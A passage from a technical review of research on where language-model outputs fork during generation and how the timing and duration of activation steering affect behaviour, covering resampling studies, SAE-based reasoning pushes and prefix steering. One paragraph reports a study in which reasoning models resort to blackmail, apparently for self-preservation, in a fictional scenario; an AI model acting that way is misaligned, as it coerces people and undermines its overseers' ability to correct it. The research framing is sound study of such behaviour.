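Sentences that set out a plan or managed uncertainty, for example by going back to an earlier step, scored higher on average than calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, declined over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply. The later calculations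 were necessary, but the model would usually carry them out once it had chosen this approach. If researchers instead cut off the reasoning and force an immediate answer, calculations score highest and sentence 13 looks unimportant.

The ranking of sentence types was similar in a second model. The scores for calculations are less reliable than those for plans because the model seldom replaces a calculation with something different. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become noisy with fewer than about ten different rewrites.

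A removed idea may also come back later in the text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where reasoning models can resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. When they resampled at only one sentence, all types of sentence looked about equally important. They then kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. By this measure, planning sentences had more influence on the decision to blackmail, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. The usual single-position test can therefore underestimate the influence of a plan that the model would soon have generated again.

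Calculations are sometimes important steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, sampled 50 continuations after each step of maths solutions by small Qwen3 models. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were rare, but in the correct solutions of a model with its reasoning mode on, calculations and uncertainty management were the types most often consequential. This partly conflicts with *Thought Anchors*, although the two studies used different models and measures, and Du and colleagues did not filter rewrites by meaning.

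It's also hard to identify the important steps by reading. In one solution, the model wrote twice that there might be an error. A general doubt about the problem's setup had no effect, but a doubt about the coordinates of one point raised the probability of the model's final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out consequential steps, and the models did better than a simple baseline but were much less accurate than the sampling noise would have allowed.

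### Where forks fall in a response

Forks can occur anywhere in a response, so "early" is a poor general description of the tokens that decide an outcome. The results for GPT-3.5 varied by task:

| Task | Responses with a change point | Where change points were common |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 27% | middle |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30% | middle and end |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 32% | middle |
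| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | end |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% | start and end |

In the two remaining tasks, change points appeared in 7% of short stories and in none of the responses about whether a coin was still heads up. The coin answers were predictable from the start.

A fork near the end may simply be the point where the model writes its answer. On one MMLU physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that gives 8.9, which was one of the options. When stating the result, the model assigned probabilities of 54% to "9" and 29% to "8", and wrote 9.8. The outcome was open until that token, so an intervention just before it might still have worked.

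Some outcomes are already likely before the response begins. Du and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B had better than even odds of success at every step in 24% of the responses they analysed with reasoning mode off, and in 61% with it on. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because they left out the longest reasoning responses, which probably came from harder problems.

Wrong answers usually developed partway through the response. Only 1% to 3% of incorrect responses without reasoning mode, and 12% of those with it, favoured their wrong answer throughout. With reasoning mode on, the probability of the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of incorrect responses. In another 24%, a single step accounted for at least half the rise.

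The probability of an outcome may rise gradually, with no forking point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. The researchers then copied increasingly long parts of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The share of continuations giving the hinted answer generally rose with each added sentence, without a jump at any one.

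Even the first token may have little effect on whether an answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that changing the first token led to different kinds of solution, but that correctness changed little as the chosen token became less likely. In one example, the 19th and 20th most likely first tokens, "Convert" and "Initially", led to the same correct answer as the two most likely.

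*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that branches solutions to competition maths problems at points chosen using the model's confidence. On one set of problems, 83% of these points came during or just after a key reasoning step. Across the experiments, branching very early often seemed to reduce accuracy. These points only show where the method branched, so they are weaker evidence about forks than results from resampling at every position.

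### What forks leave open about steering

Resampling shows where the model's own likely continuations lead to different outcomes, but not where a push on the model's internal state would succeed. A push might promote a token with a probability of 1%, which the 5% cut-off would have excluded from the analysis, or alter the KV cache without changing the next token. Even at a clear fork, a push can fail if it is too weak or doesn't favour the desired branch.

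*The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an intervention did change the choice at a fork. Llama-3.2-3B was given a problem about dividing cookies among the people at a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", its most likely next token was a comma, and it then left the host out of the count. The token "invited", which led to the right answer, had a probability of 16%. When Liu and colleagues weakened an internal direction that favours common tokens, "invited" became the most likely token. They weakened the direction at every token, so the example doesn't establish that intervening only at the fork would have been enough.

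Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, compared forks with steering more systematically, though only on four questions chosen because Llama-3.2 3B's answer was uncertain. Starting from each token of the base path, they steered the model towards a chosen answer and measured how much more often it gave that answer than without steering. In one problem, steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly well until the 114th token, where the model wrote "loss" and steering success dropped almost to zero. Across the four questions, steering success and the unsteered probability of the chosen answer had an average correlation of 0.64 on logarithmic scales.

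These results suggest that a model is easier to steer while the desired answer is still a likely continuation. But Zur and colleagues steered until the end of each response, so starting earlier also meant steering for longer. The difference in duration could account for part of a slower decline, but it can't explain the sudden drop at "loss", because starting one token later barely shortens the steering.

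## The same steering push applied at different steps

An experiment that compares early with late steering should change only the timing, and not the duration as well, as Zur and colleagues did. A fair test keeps five things the same:

- The direction, since different vectors promote different behaviours.
- The layer. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, found that the best strength tended to rise with depth, along with the length of the state vector.
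- The strength of the push at each steered token.
- The number of steered tokens.
- The room left in the response, since a model that has nearly finished can't do much with a push towards step-by-step reasoning.

The number of tokens left to write after the push is the hardest of these factors to control, because in a response of fixed length a later push always leaves fewer. Experiments that edit the text at different points have the same problem.

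*Right Token, Right Time* comes close to this design. It sets an intervention budget, the share of tokens that an experimenter may steer in one response, and compares rules for choosing those tokens. All the rules use the same direction, layer, strength per token and decoding settings. The tests use Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with pushes that make text less toxic or add fear or sadness to it. The comparison can show how much the choice of tokens matters, but the chosen tokens can differ in other ways besides how early or late they come.

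### How strong a push each position can take

Using the same strength everywhere isn't always fair, because a push that is harmless at one position can wreck the text at another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, steered two chat models towards 100 concepts, such as C/C++ syntax. For each choice of tokens, they looked for the lowest strength at which most responses became incoherent, and used it as the maximum:

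| Steered tokens | Maximum for Gemma-2B | Maximum for LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

If an experimenter compares steering positions at a single strength, the choice of strength can decide which position looks better. At a strength of 3, the push at the last prompt token is at 6% of its limit in Gemma and 4% in LLaMA, so it may fail only because it is too weak. At a strength of 50, the push at the last prompt token is at its limit in Gemma, but steering every token is at 17 times its limit and would produce nonsense.

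Matching the total amount of steering doesn't solve the problem. Responses could be up to 32 tokens long, so steering all output tokens could add about 32 times as much as steering the last prompt token alone, yet the two had the same maximum. The recorded values are round and probably approximate, but they don't give a simple rate for trading strength against duration. Zhu and Zhu argue that a brief push at the start is often enough, but also note that the right strength and duration depend on the task.

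An experimenter could instead test each position at the same fraction of its own maximum strength. That would show what steering can achieve at each position before the text breaks down, whereas equal strengths show where a given push has the most effect. A high maximum could also mean that the push does very little at that position, so the experimenter would still have to measure the change in behaviour. Gao and colleagues compared groups of tokens, not early and late decoding steps.

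Steered responses soon contain different words, which makes them hard to compare token by token. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) therefore keeps the text of a response fixed and measures how steering changes the probability of each word in it. The test used a model that describes images and sometimes mentions objects that aren't there. Steering with constant strength changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to this problem. A second schedule used annotations to push harder at important words, such as names of objects, and its effects were concentrated there, as its design nearly guaranteed. The test does show how much of a constant push goes to other words, but because the text is fixed, it can't show what the model would have written under steering.

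### A push towards reasoning at step 1

He and colleagues looked for a push that makes a model reason even when the prompt tells it to answer directly. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that re-expresses a model's state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features linked to reasoning in four steps:

1. They gave the model 1,000 maths problems from the training set of GSM8K under two prompts. One asked for the answer without explanations, the other for step-by-step reasoning.
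2. They measured each feature's activity at the first decoding step and averaged it for each prompt.
3. They kept the features whose two averages differed most.
4. They steered with each of these features on its own, and selected those that had a consistently positive effect.

To steer with feature k, they increased its activity aₖ, measured before the SAE sets weak features to zero:

a′ₖ = aₖ + α × (average of |aₖ|)

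They then converted the features back into a state vector twice, with and without the increase, and added the difference to the model's state. An SAE doesn't reproduce the state exactly, and using the difference keeps that error out of the model. The push adds to the feature's activity instead of multiplying it, so it can also switch on an inactive feature.

In the main experiment, He and colleagues steered only at step 1. They used one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen model and ten in each Gemma model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on the science questions of GPQA.

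| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, steered | GSM8K, chain of thought | GPQA, direct | GPQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 41.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 32.8 | 27.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 30.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 32.3 | 33.3 |

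On GSM8K, one steering push at a single step gave Llama-3.1-8B 89% of the improvement it got from a chain-of-thought prompt. The steered responses averaged 83 tokens, compared with 234 for chain of thought. Steering with randomly chosen features gave an average accuracy of only 26.1%, so the gain depended on the feature. On a logic task from BIG-Bench Hard, steering raised the model's accuracy from 50.8% to 61.6%, while chain of thought reached 77.2%.

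An ordinary steering vector, built from the difference between the model's average states under the two prompts, can also work at step 1. With this vector, Llama-3.1-8B reached 68.4% on GSM8K. The same method barely changed Qwen3-4B's score, which went from 34.5% to 34.6%.

Steering didn't help Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, where the model answered one fewer question correctly. He et al. suggest that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning, since chain-of-thought prompts lowered the scores of all six models. But a length limit may explain some of those low scores. The two Qwen models averaged 508 and 510 tokens per chain-of-thought response with very little variation, which would be expected if a limit of about 512 tokens had cut off most responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, wrote more than 3,500 tokens per response. Steering raised its score from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to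 its chain-of-thought score of 42.9%.

A length limit can't explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B, though. Its steered responses to GPQA averaged 43 tokens, so in most cases the push didn't get the model to start a long solution. He et al. report that models sometimes resisted a strong push, writing that the question didn't need step-by-step reasoning and then answering directly.

They also tested whether the Llama feature merely reflects the style of a worked solution by asking the model to restate each problem using words such as "First" and "Next" without doing any calculations. The feature was even less active than under the direct prompt, so it doesn't simply respond to such wording.

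The evidence that the feature normally starts the model's reasoning is weaker. Its peak activity in the first 20 steps averaged 0.10 under chain-of-thought prompts and 0.01 under direct prompts, and its correlation with the type of prompt was only 0.14. The standard deviation under chain of thought was 0.41, four times the average, which suggests that the feature stayed near zero in most responses. Steering the feature may still be an effective way to start reasoning, even if the feature seldom does so without steering.

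### Moving the push to later steps

To test the effect of timing, He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at only one decoding step on GSM8K and moved that step later from run to run. They tried this with the single selected feature and with the ten highest-ranked features. Earlier pushes worked better in both cases. With one feature, the effect fell sharply after step 1 and accuracy soon approached the unsteered level. With ten features, the effect faded gradually.

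Some of this decline occurs because responses end before the push is applied, not because the model becomes harder to steer. As He and colleagues point out, some direct answers end after about three tokens, so a push planned for step 5 never happens. If 60% of responses had ended by then, the average gain would drop from 49 percentage points to about 20, even if the push still worked as well on the other 40%. A fairer comparison would use only responses that were still running at the latest step tested.

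Responses that had already ended can't explain the difference between steering one feature and steering ten. The model runs unsteered until the push, so at any given step both versions have about the same share of unfinished responses. Steering ten features still helped at some of the later steps where steering one did not, so some responses had enough room left to benefit. He et al. infer that one feature can trigger reasoning early, while sustained reasoning depends on several. But steering ten features may also make a larger push, which would probably keep working for longer. Separating these explanations would require pushes of the same size.

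The unfinished responses may also be unrepresentative, because a response that is still going after several tokens is more likely to contain some reasoning already. Steering adds little in that case. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought, the same push at step 1 raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 84.1%.

The feature selection also favors step 1. He et al. picked features by their activity at the first step and used the settings from their step 1 experiments. Another feature or strength might have worked better at step 5. They also tried selecting features by their average activity over the whole response and found this less effective, but that test doesn't identify the best push for each step.

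The direct prompt also puts the important choice at step 1, where a model following the prompt gives a number instead of starting to reason. Once the model has written "16", a push towards reasoning has to make it go back over an answer that is already in the text. The sharp drop after step 1 is therefore good evidence that this push has to come before the answer, but much weaker evidence that first tokens are special in responses that don't begin with the answer.

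### Measuring the direction at one step and using it at another

The experiment by Zur and colleagues has the opposite bias. They built each steering vector from 500 responses that ended in the desired answer and 500 that ended in a different answer. They tried vectors measured at different tokens and kept the one that best separated the two groups. For the profit-and-loss question, that vector came from token 200, near the end of the response. If measuring a direction late favours late steering, this choice should have helped the late pushes, but steering success still collapsed at token 114.

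Their scoring also gives late pushes more room for a high score in this example. They took the share of ten continuations in which the steered model gave the desired answer, and subtracted the probability of that answer without steering. If the unsteered probability is 40%, the score can't exceed 60 points, but if it is near zero, the score can reach almost 100. The unsteered probability was lower at late steps, yet late pushes still scored close to zero. With only ten continuations per token, the smaller ups and downs are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that lasts for the rest of the response.

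But a vector from the end of a response may represent something other than the choice of an answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes to read a model's final answer from its state during a puzzle with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B's conclusion first named the answer, the probe was right 18% of the time, no better than chance. One token before, it was right 86% of the time. The increase could mean that the model had just chosen its answer, or only that it was about to write the name.

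To tell these apart, Han and colleagues looked at the model's state at the token before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, in responses that hadn't yet named the right one. A probe trained to read the next name from these states was right 97% of the time, while one trained to read the final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. So in this task the state mostly carried the next word.

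The pattern didn't hold in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, though that test also used different questions and a different type of probe. Even so, an experimenter who adds one fixed vector at every step can't assume that it represents the same thing each time. The steering experiments by Han and colleagues failed their own checks, so it remains unknown whether such a vector also has different effects at different steps.

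### Steering the tense of a verb

Some steering targets depend on a single word, whereas reasoning and final answers affect most of a response. Klerings and colleagues steered the tense of English sentences, which shows mostly in the verb. They found directions for past, present and future from labelled sentences and added them at every decoding step. With prompts that allowed any sentence, this produced a readable sentence in the intended tense 94% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 96% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The content often changed too. For one prompt, Llama normally wrote that the sun was shining, but when steered towards the future it wrote about going to the store for milk.

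Klerings and colleagues then varied the position of the push on a few examples. In one task, the model had to copy a sentence, "It is snowing." In another, it had to turn "It was snowing." into the present tense. Without steering, Llama wrote "It is snowing." in both cases. The researchers pushed towards the past:

| Where they steered | Result when copying | Result when changing tense |
|---|---|---|
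| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Prompt-final token (step 1) | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| "It", just before the verb (step 2) | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| "is", the first verb token (step 3) | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Every generated token | It was a day | It was a year |

The push at step 1 came too early. It acted on the choice of "It", which fits either tense, and its effect didn't last long enough to change the next word. The push at step 3 came too late, because the model had already written "is". Of the single-step pushes, only the one at step 2, which acted on the choice between "is" and "was", changed the tense in both tasks. Steering at every step also changed the tense, but it disrupted the sentence.

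In these examples, the push worked best at the token just before the verb, not at the start of the response. But the verb is the second word of the sentence, so the two positions are only one step apart. A sentence such as "The keys to the old cabinet by the window were missing" would be a better test, because its verb is the tenth word. If the push has to come just before the verb, it should work just before "were" and fail at step 1. The evidence so far is also thin, since Klerings and colleagues tried two tenses and three examples per task, and describe the study as qualitative.

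Steering one position off can matter for other targets too. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examines where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the researchers took 200 questions whose correct answer was option A and pushed Llama-3.2-3B towards option B. Steering at the second-to-last token of the question had a stronger and more stable effect than steering at the last one. The last token is usually a question mark, and the researchers suggest that its state varies too little in meaning to be useful. If so, the latest position before a decision isn't always the best place to steer.

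### Disturbing an image as the model draws it

Autoregressive image generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens that each stand for a small patch, usually row by row from the top. In *Group Critical-Token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to about 58 tokens at a time, roughly a tenth of a picture. Noise in tokens 0 to 58 changed the overall structure of the image, while noise in tokens 250 to 308 changed only local details.

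This test disturbs the same number of tokens each time, but the number of tokens left to generate varies. By token 250, the model has already drawn much of the picture, and later noise can't change that part, whereas noise at the start can affect nearly all of it. Some of the difference therefore follows from the order of drawing and would appear even if every token had the same influence on the tokens after it. Zhang and colleagues show example pictures but no measurements, so readers can't tell how much of the difference remains after accounting for the order.

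In Zhang and colleagues' training experiments, however, early tokens had no clear advantage over well-chosen tokens from elsewhere in the image. They trained an image model, Janus-Pro-1B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for pictures that match the prompt, and let only a tenth of the tokens contribute to each update. Using the first tenth raised the model's score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, from 0.73 to 0.82. Choosing tokens near structural boundaries in the picture gave 0.81, and choosing tokens that differed most between pictures for the same prompt gave 0.82. All three choices beat a random selection. These results come from changing how the model was trained, which isn't the same as intervening while it generates an image.

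## How much a brief push at the start achieves

Experiments that move a push from step to step test its timing but not its duration. Many steering methods push at every token until the response ends, which is unnecessary if the behaviour continues by itself once it has begun. Zhu and Zhu tested whether it does with Prefix Steering, which pushes at a fixed number of consecutive tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. A one-token push acts directly only on step 1. A five-token push covers the last prompt token and the first four generated tokens, so it acts directly on steps 1 to 5.

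### One token, five tokens or the whole response

Zhu and Zhu used four models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. In three of the five tasks, they pushed the models to refuse harmful requests from HarmBench, to write positively, or to be polite. The other two tasks concerned the format of the final answer to a maths problem. For each task, they built a vector by taking the difference between average states at the last token of the prompt. They then either added the vector to the model's state or used COAST, which turns the state to a chosen angle with the vector without changing the state's length.

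Zhu and Zhu measured control, the share of responses with the desired behaviour, and capability, the steered model's accuracy on other tasks. For refusal, sentiment and politeness, capability was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The added vectors could be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 times as long as an average state. Zhu and Zhu used 50 tuning examples to choose the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy, so a model that scored 60% without steering would have to score at least 48% with it.

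On OLMo 3 7B, a short push gave most of the control that full steering gave on HarmBench and lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy less. A longer push added a little control but lowered accuracy further. Increasing the strength partly made up for a shorter push, but under full steering it added little safety and lowered accuracy a lot. The other models and tasks generally followed the same pattern, although full steering sometimes gave stronger control.

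It makes sense that a brief push reduces accuracy less, since full steering disturbs the model's state at every token and an MMLU-Pro response could be up to 1,024 tokens long. But each available strength was ten times the one below it, so the best strength for full steering may have fallen between two of them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a brief push works than of how much accuracy it preserves.

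Short pushes that stopped abruptly also compared well with more elaborate schedules on OLMo 3 7B. Zhu and Zhu tried a push that faded linearly, one that faded exponentially, and two that adjusted their strength to the model's current state. Several of these gave more control on particular tasks, but none consistently beat the short pushes on both control and capability. The exponential schedule was not brief, since it still had 37% of its original strength after 128 tokens. The five-token push gave more control than the one-token push but preserved less accuracy.

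How steering compared with prompting depended on the task. Instructions such as "Respond politely and respectfully" worked well for politeness and sentiment, while steering gave stronger control over refusals. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) observes that steering often does worse than prompting, so it trains a steering method to imitate a prompt's effects, varying the steering strength by position.

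### An effect on the last line of a solution

Refusal is an easy test for an early push, because a refusal usually shows in its first words. The two formatting tasks are harder, because the format counted only if it appeared on the last line of a solution that could run to 4,096 tokens. In both tasks, the model had to solve a competition problem from MATH-500 and finish with a separate line beginning "The answer is". One task required the answer in a LaTeX box, and the other required it in plain text.

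Zhu and Zhu built the direction from 50 problems by comparing the model's state with and without the formatting instruction. They then steered the model on 400 other problems without giving it the instruction. Pushes lasting one or five tokens still affected the format of the final line, which came after all the reasoning.

The plain-text version is more convincing than the boxed one. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a request for plain text has to override that tendency. Prompting worked well for boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control over plain ones. Both tasks change only a single line, though, so they don't show whether a brief push could maintain a behaviour that has to appear in every sentence.

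### Why one steered token can act like an instruction

In Zhu and Zhu's proof, one steered token replaces both the last prompt token and an added instruction token. Suppose an attention head gives the last prompt token a weight of 1 and would give the instruction token a weight of 3. The steered token then needs a weight of 4 and a value equal to one quarter of its own original value plus three quarters of the instruction token's.

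The next generated token has a different query, which may weight the two tokens 1 to 5. The correct mixture would then be one sixth and five sixths, but the steered token's value would still be one quarter and three quarters. The match still holds if the change in the query preserves both the ratio between the original weights and the factor by which steering multiplies the steered token's weight. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, these conditions rule out changes in at most two dimensions, so the query can change freely in at least 126. For other changes, the error is at most proportional to how far the query moves in the ruled-out dimensions.

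Replacing more prompt tokens or steering more positions can add further conditions. In 100 examples on OLMo 3 7B, the match between steering and prompting tended to get worse as either number rose, so steering more tokens doesn't necessarily make steering more like a prompt.

#### Trading positions for strength

Another of the paper's results, Lemma 5, gives the strength at which a push on one token matches a weaker push on several. Let λ be the strength at each token in a set S, and β the strength at a single token j from that set. The matching strength is

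β* = λ × (total attention on the tokens in S) / (attention on token j)

Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the prompt-final token and 5%, 5%, 10% and 20% to the first four generated tokens, for a total of 50%. If the experimenter pushes all five tokens with strength 0.1, this adds 0.1 × 50% = 0.05 units of the vector's effect to the head's output. To get the same effect by pushing only the prompt-final token, the experimenter would need a strength of 0.5, because 0.5 × 10% = 0.05.

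A few tokens later, the same head may give the prompt-final token only 2% of its attention and the five tokens together 40%. A single push would now need strength 0.1 × 40/2 = 2 to match the five weaker pushes, so no single strength matches at both steps. A single push of strength 0.5 adds only 0.01 here, a quarter of the 0.04 that the five weaker pushes add.

The formula also assumes that the push leaves the attention weights unchanged, although it alters the token's key. The lemma limits the resulting error to

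|c|/4 × [D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²)U]

where c is the change in a token's attention score when the vector is added once, D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and U is the length of the change that the vector makes to a value. With c = 0.2 and D = U = 1, the limit is 0.043 for the push of strength 0.5 and 0.31 for the push of strength 2. The second figure is almost eight times the intended effect of 0.04, so the guarantee is of little use for strong pushes, even if the actual error is smaller.

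Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on OLMo 3 7B by comparing one strong push with pushes of strength 0.1 at 128 positions. Of the strengths they tried for the single push, the one the formula predicted gave the lowest average error in the attention output.

#### What the fixed states leave out

The theory holds the model's other states fixed, so it leaves out a push's effects on later layers and on the choice of tokens. It also leaves out the normalisation and position information that real attention uses. Full steering also pushes the token that the model is currently processing, which can affect the next prediction without going through attention. The theory does not cover this effect.

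A second difficulty is that one vector has to work for every attention head in a layer. The paper's appendix gives a two-head example in which a suitable vector exists for each head separately, but no single vector works for both.

The best strength for matching attention may not be the best one for changing behaviour. A single push that reproduced all the effects of full steering might also reproduce the damage to accuracy. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose their strengths by testing behaviour. The formula may also require more strength than a single token can take. Gao and colleagues found that the maximum strength was the same for the last prompt token as for the full set of output tokens, so if full steering is already at its limit, strengthening the single push to match it could make the text incoherent.

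### Steering a few prompt tokens

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, tested brief steering with vectors they trained for the purpose. Their method steers the first two and last two prompt tokens, and no generated tokens. In Gemma's chat format, the last two prompt tokens are only the word "model" and a line break, which come just before the response.

They used AxBench, a test in which the model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response to an unrelated instruction. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. With the better of two training methods, the results were:

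| Model | Prompting | Steering every token | Steering four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.10 |

Steering four tokens did at least as well as steering the whole sequence, though the difference for Gemma-2-9B was small. In a smaller test on ten concepts, steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores on all three models but lower overall scores than steering only four tokens.

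The cost to other abilities differed far more. Bao and colleagues gave the steered models a short version of GSM8K and, separately, instructions that told them to avoid the concept. For Qwen2.5-32B, the averages over 50 concepts were:

| Method | Maths accuracy | Steering score when the instruction forbids the concept |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.0% | – |
| Prompting | 93.4% | 0.13 |
| Every token | 6.9% | 0.93 |
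| Every token, 80% strength | 25.9% | 0.72 |
| Every token, 50% strength | 77.6% | 0.14 |
| Four prompt tokens | 79.2% | 0.78 |

Steering every token at full strength nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve maths problems. Halving the strength restored most of the accuracy, but the model then mostly followed the instruction to avoid the concept. Steering only the first four tokens gave about the same accuracy as half-strength steering and much more control. Steering every token at full strength still gave the most control against a contrary instruction, so continued steering is useful when something in the context works against it.

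A brief push can also preserve accuracy by having little effect. The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long because they included worked examples, and on them Gemma-2-2B scored only 0.36 out of 2 for including the concept when Bao and colleagues steered four tokens, compared with 1.42 when they steered every token. Its better accuracy with the brief push may therefore be partly because the push often failed to introduce the concept. Qwen2.5-32B is stronger evidence that a brief push can work while preserving accuracy, since its concept scores were much closer, at 1.02 and 1.28.

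Bao and colleagues found that the directions trained for four tokens and for the whole sequence had little in common, with a cosine similarity below 0.25 (identical directions score 1). They conclude that one can't simply apply an ordinary steering vector to a few prompt tokens. Zhu and Zhu did apply ordinary vectors briefly, with good results, but their targets were refusal, tone and answer format. Fitting an arbitrary concept into an unrelated response may need a more specialised direction. With the simpler training method, the concepts that worked worst in Gemma-2-2B mostly concerned code, such as the markers that end a comment.

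### A push that fades

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reduced the push gradually. The strength at generation step t, counting from zero, was

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where α is the starting strength and ω and k control how fast it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength drops from 400 to 119 at the second step, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. Most of the push therefore falls on the first few tokens.

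Xie used SAE features linked to reasoning in two Gemma-2 models that had no training as chat assistants. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems for which the correct number appeared anywhere in the output, a lenient way of scoring:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Fading push | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| One word added to the prompt | 18.4 | 51.6 |
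| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3 | 69.7 |

Adding a single word ("Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one) worked almost as well as the push, so the push may help mainly by giving the text a suitable opening.

Keeping the push at full strength made the output worse. At a constant strength of 600, the smaller model wrote "Since" over and over. Weaker constant pushes avoided a complete collapse but still gave worse results than the fading push, and slower fading also lowered accuracy. In this task, the push had to stop so that the model could do the calculation.

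For formatting tasks, Xie used constant steering instead. It made 95.6% of responses entirely lowercase, compared with none without steering and 80% with a written instruction. Lowercase text is a demanding target because a single capital letter anywhere breaks the rule. Xie did not try a fading push on this task, so the result doesn't show that constant steering is necessary.

### Why states before a behaviour give good directions

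Zhu and Zhu measured their directions at the prompt-final token, where the push also began. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much the place of measurement matters. They gave three chat models 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, using many emojis or refusing. They always added the finished vector during generation and changed only the text and positions from which they had built it. The table shows average success at the best layers and strengths:

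| Text used to build the vector | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Request and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Vectors taken from answers alone were the weakest, even though an answer full of emojis, for example, shows the emoji behavior directly. The clearest comparison is between vectors taken at the last token of a request and vectors taken at the last token of a request followed by a finished answer. Both use a single state and both include the request, but the success rate was almost twice as high for vectors taken before the answer.

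Ye and colleagues explain this by what the model is about to write. Just before the answer, the state has to contain information that helps produce it. Once the answer is complete, the emojis are still in the text, but predicting the next token no longer requires the state to contain information for producing more of them.

One test of this explanation used 16 simple tasks, such as giving "small" as the opposite of "big". Vectors from states just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that already contained the answer. The test isn't perfectly controlled, because the first kind of vector came from a single token and the second from an average over the text.

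Vectors averaged over a request and its answer worked fairly well in the main experiment, possibly because an emoji-heavy answer contains many points where another emoji is about to appear. When Ye and colleagues removed the component of these vectors along a direction measured before the behaviour, success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama.

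The best place to measure a direction is sometimes partway through a response. For the concept "dog", one source text stopped mid-answer, after "I feel less stressed with my", and the model had also seen an instruction and examples that made "dog" a likely next word. For all three models, states from texts like this gave better directions than states from the last token of a plain request.

Such a state also contains information about the unfinished sentence. To remove that information, Ye and colleagues subtracted the state that the same sentence produced without the instruction and examples. In Gemma, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors to 86.3%, from 60.1% with an ordinary comparison set.

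Ye and colleagues pushed throughout generation in every case, so these results concern where to measure a direction. They also give a reason for caution about the early pushes. A direction measured at the prompt's last token is well suited to step 1, where the model is about to begin the behaviour. It may have less effect at token 50 because it fits that position poorly, even if the outcome could still change.

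### The missing test of a late push

A short early push can be enough, but a short later push might also work. Zhu and Zhu started every window and schedule, including those in their appendices, at the last token of the prompt. Bao and colleagues steered only the prompt, and Xie's fading push was always strongest at the first step. They compared short early pushes with longer ones, but never with an equally short push that began later.

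Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful requests without steering. These invented results show two possibilities:

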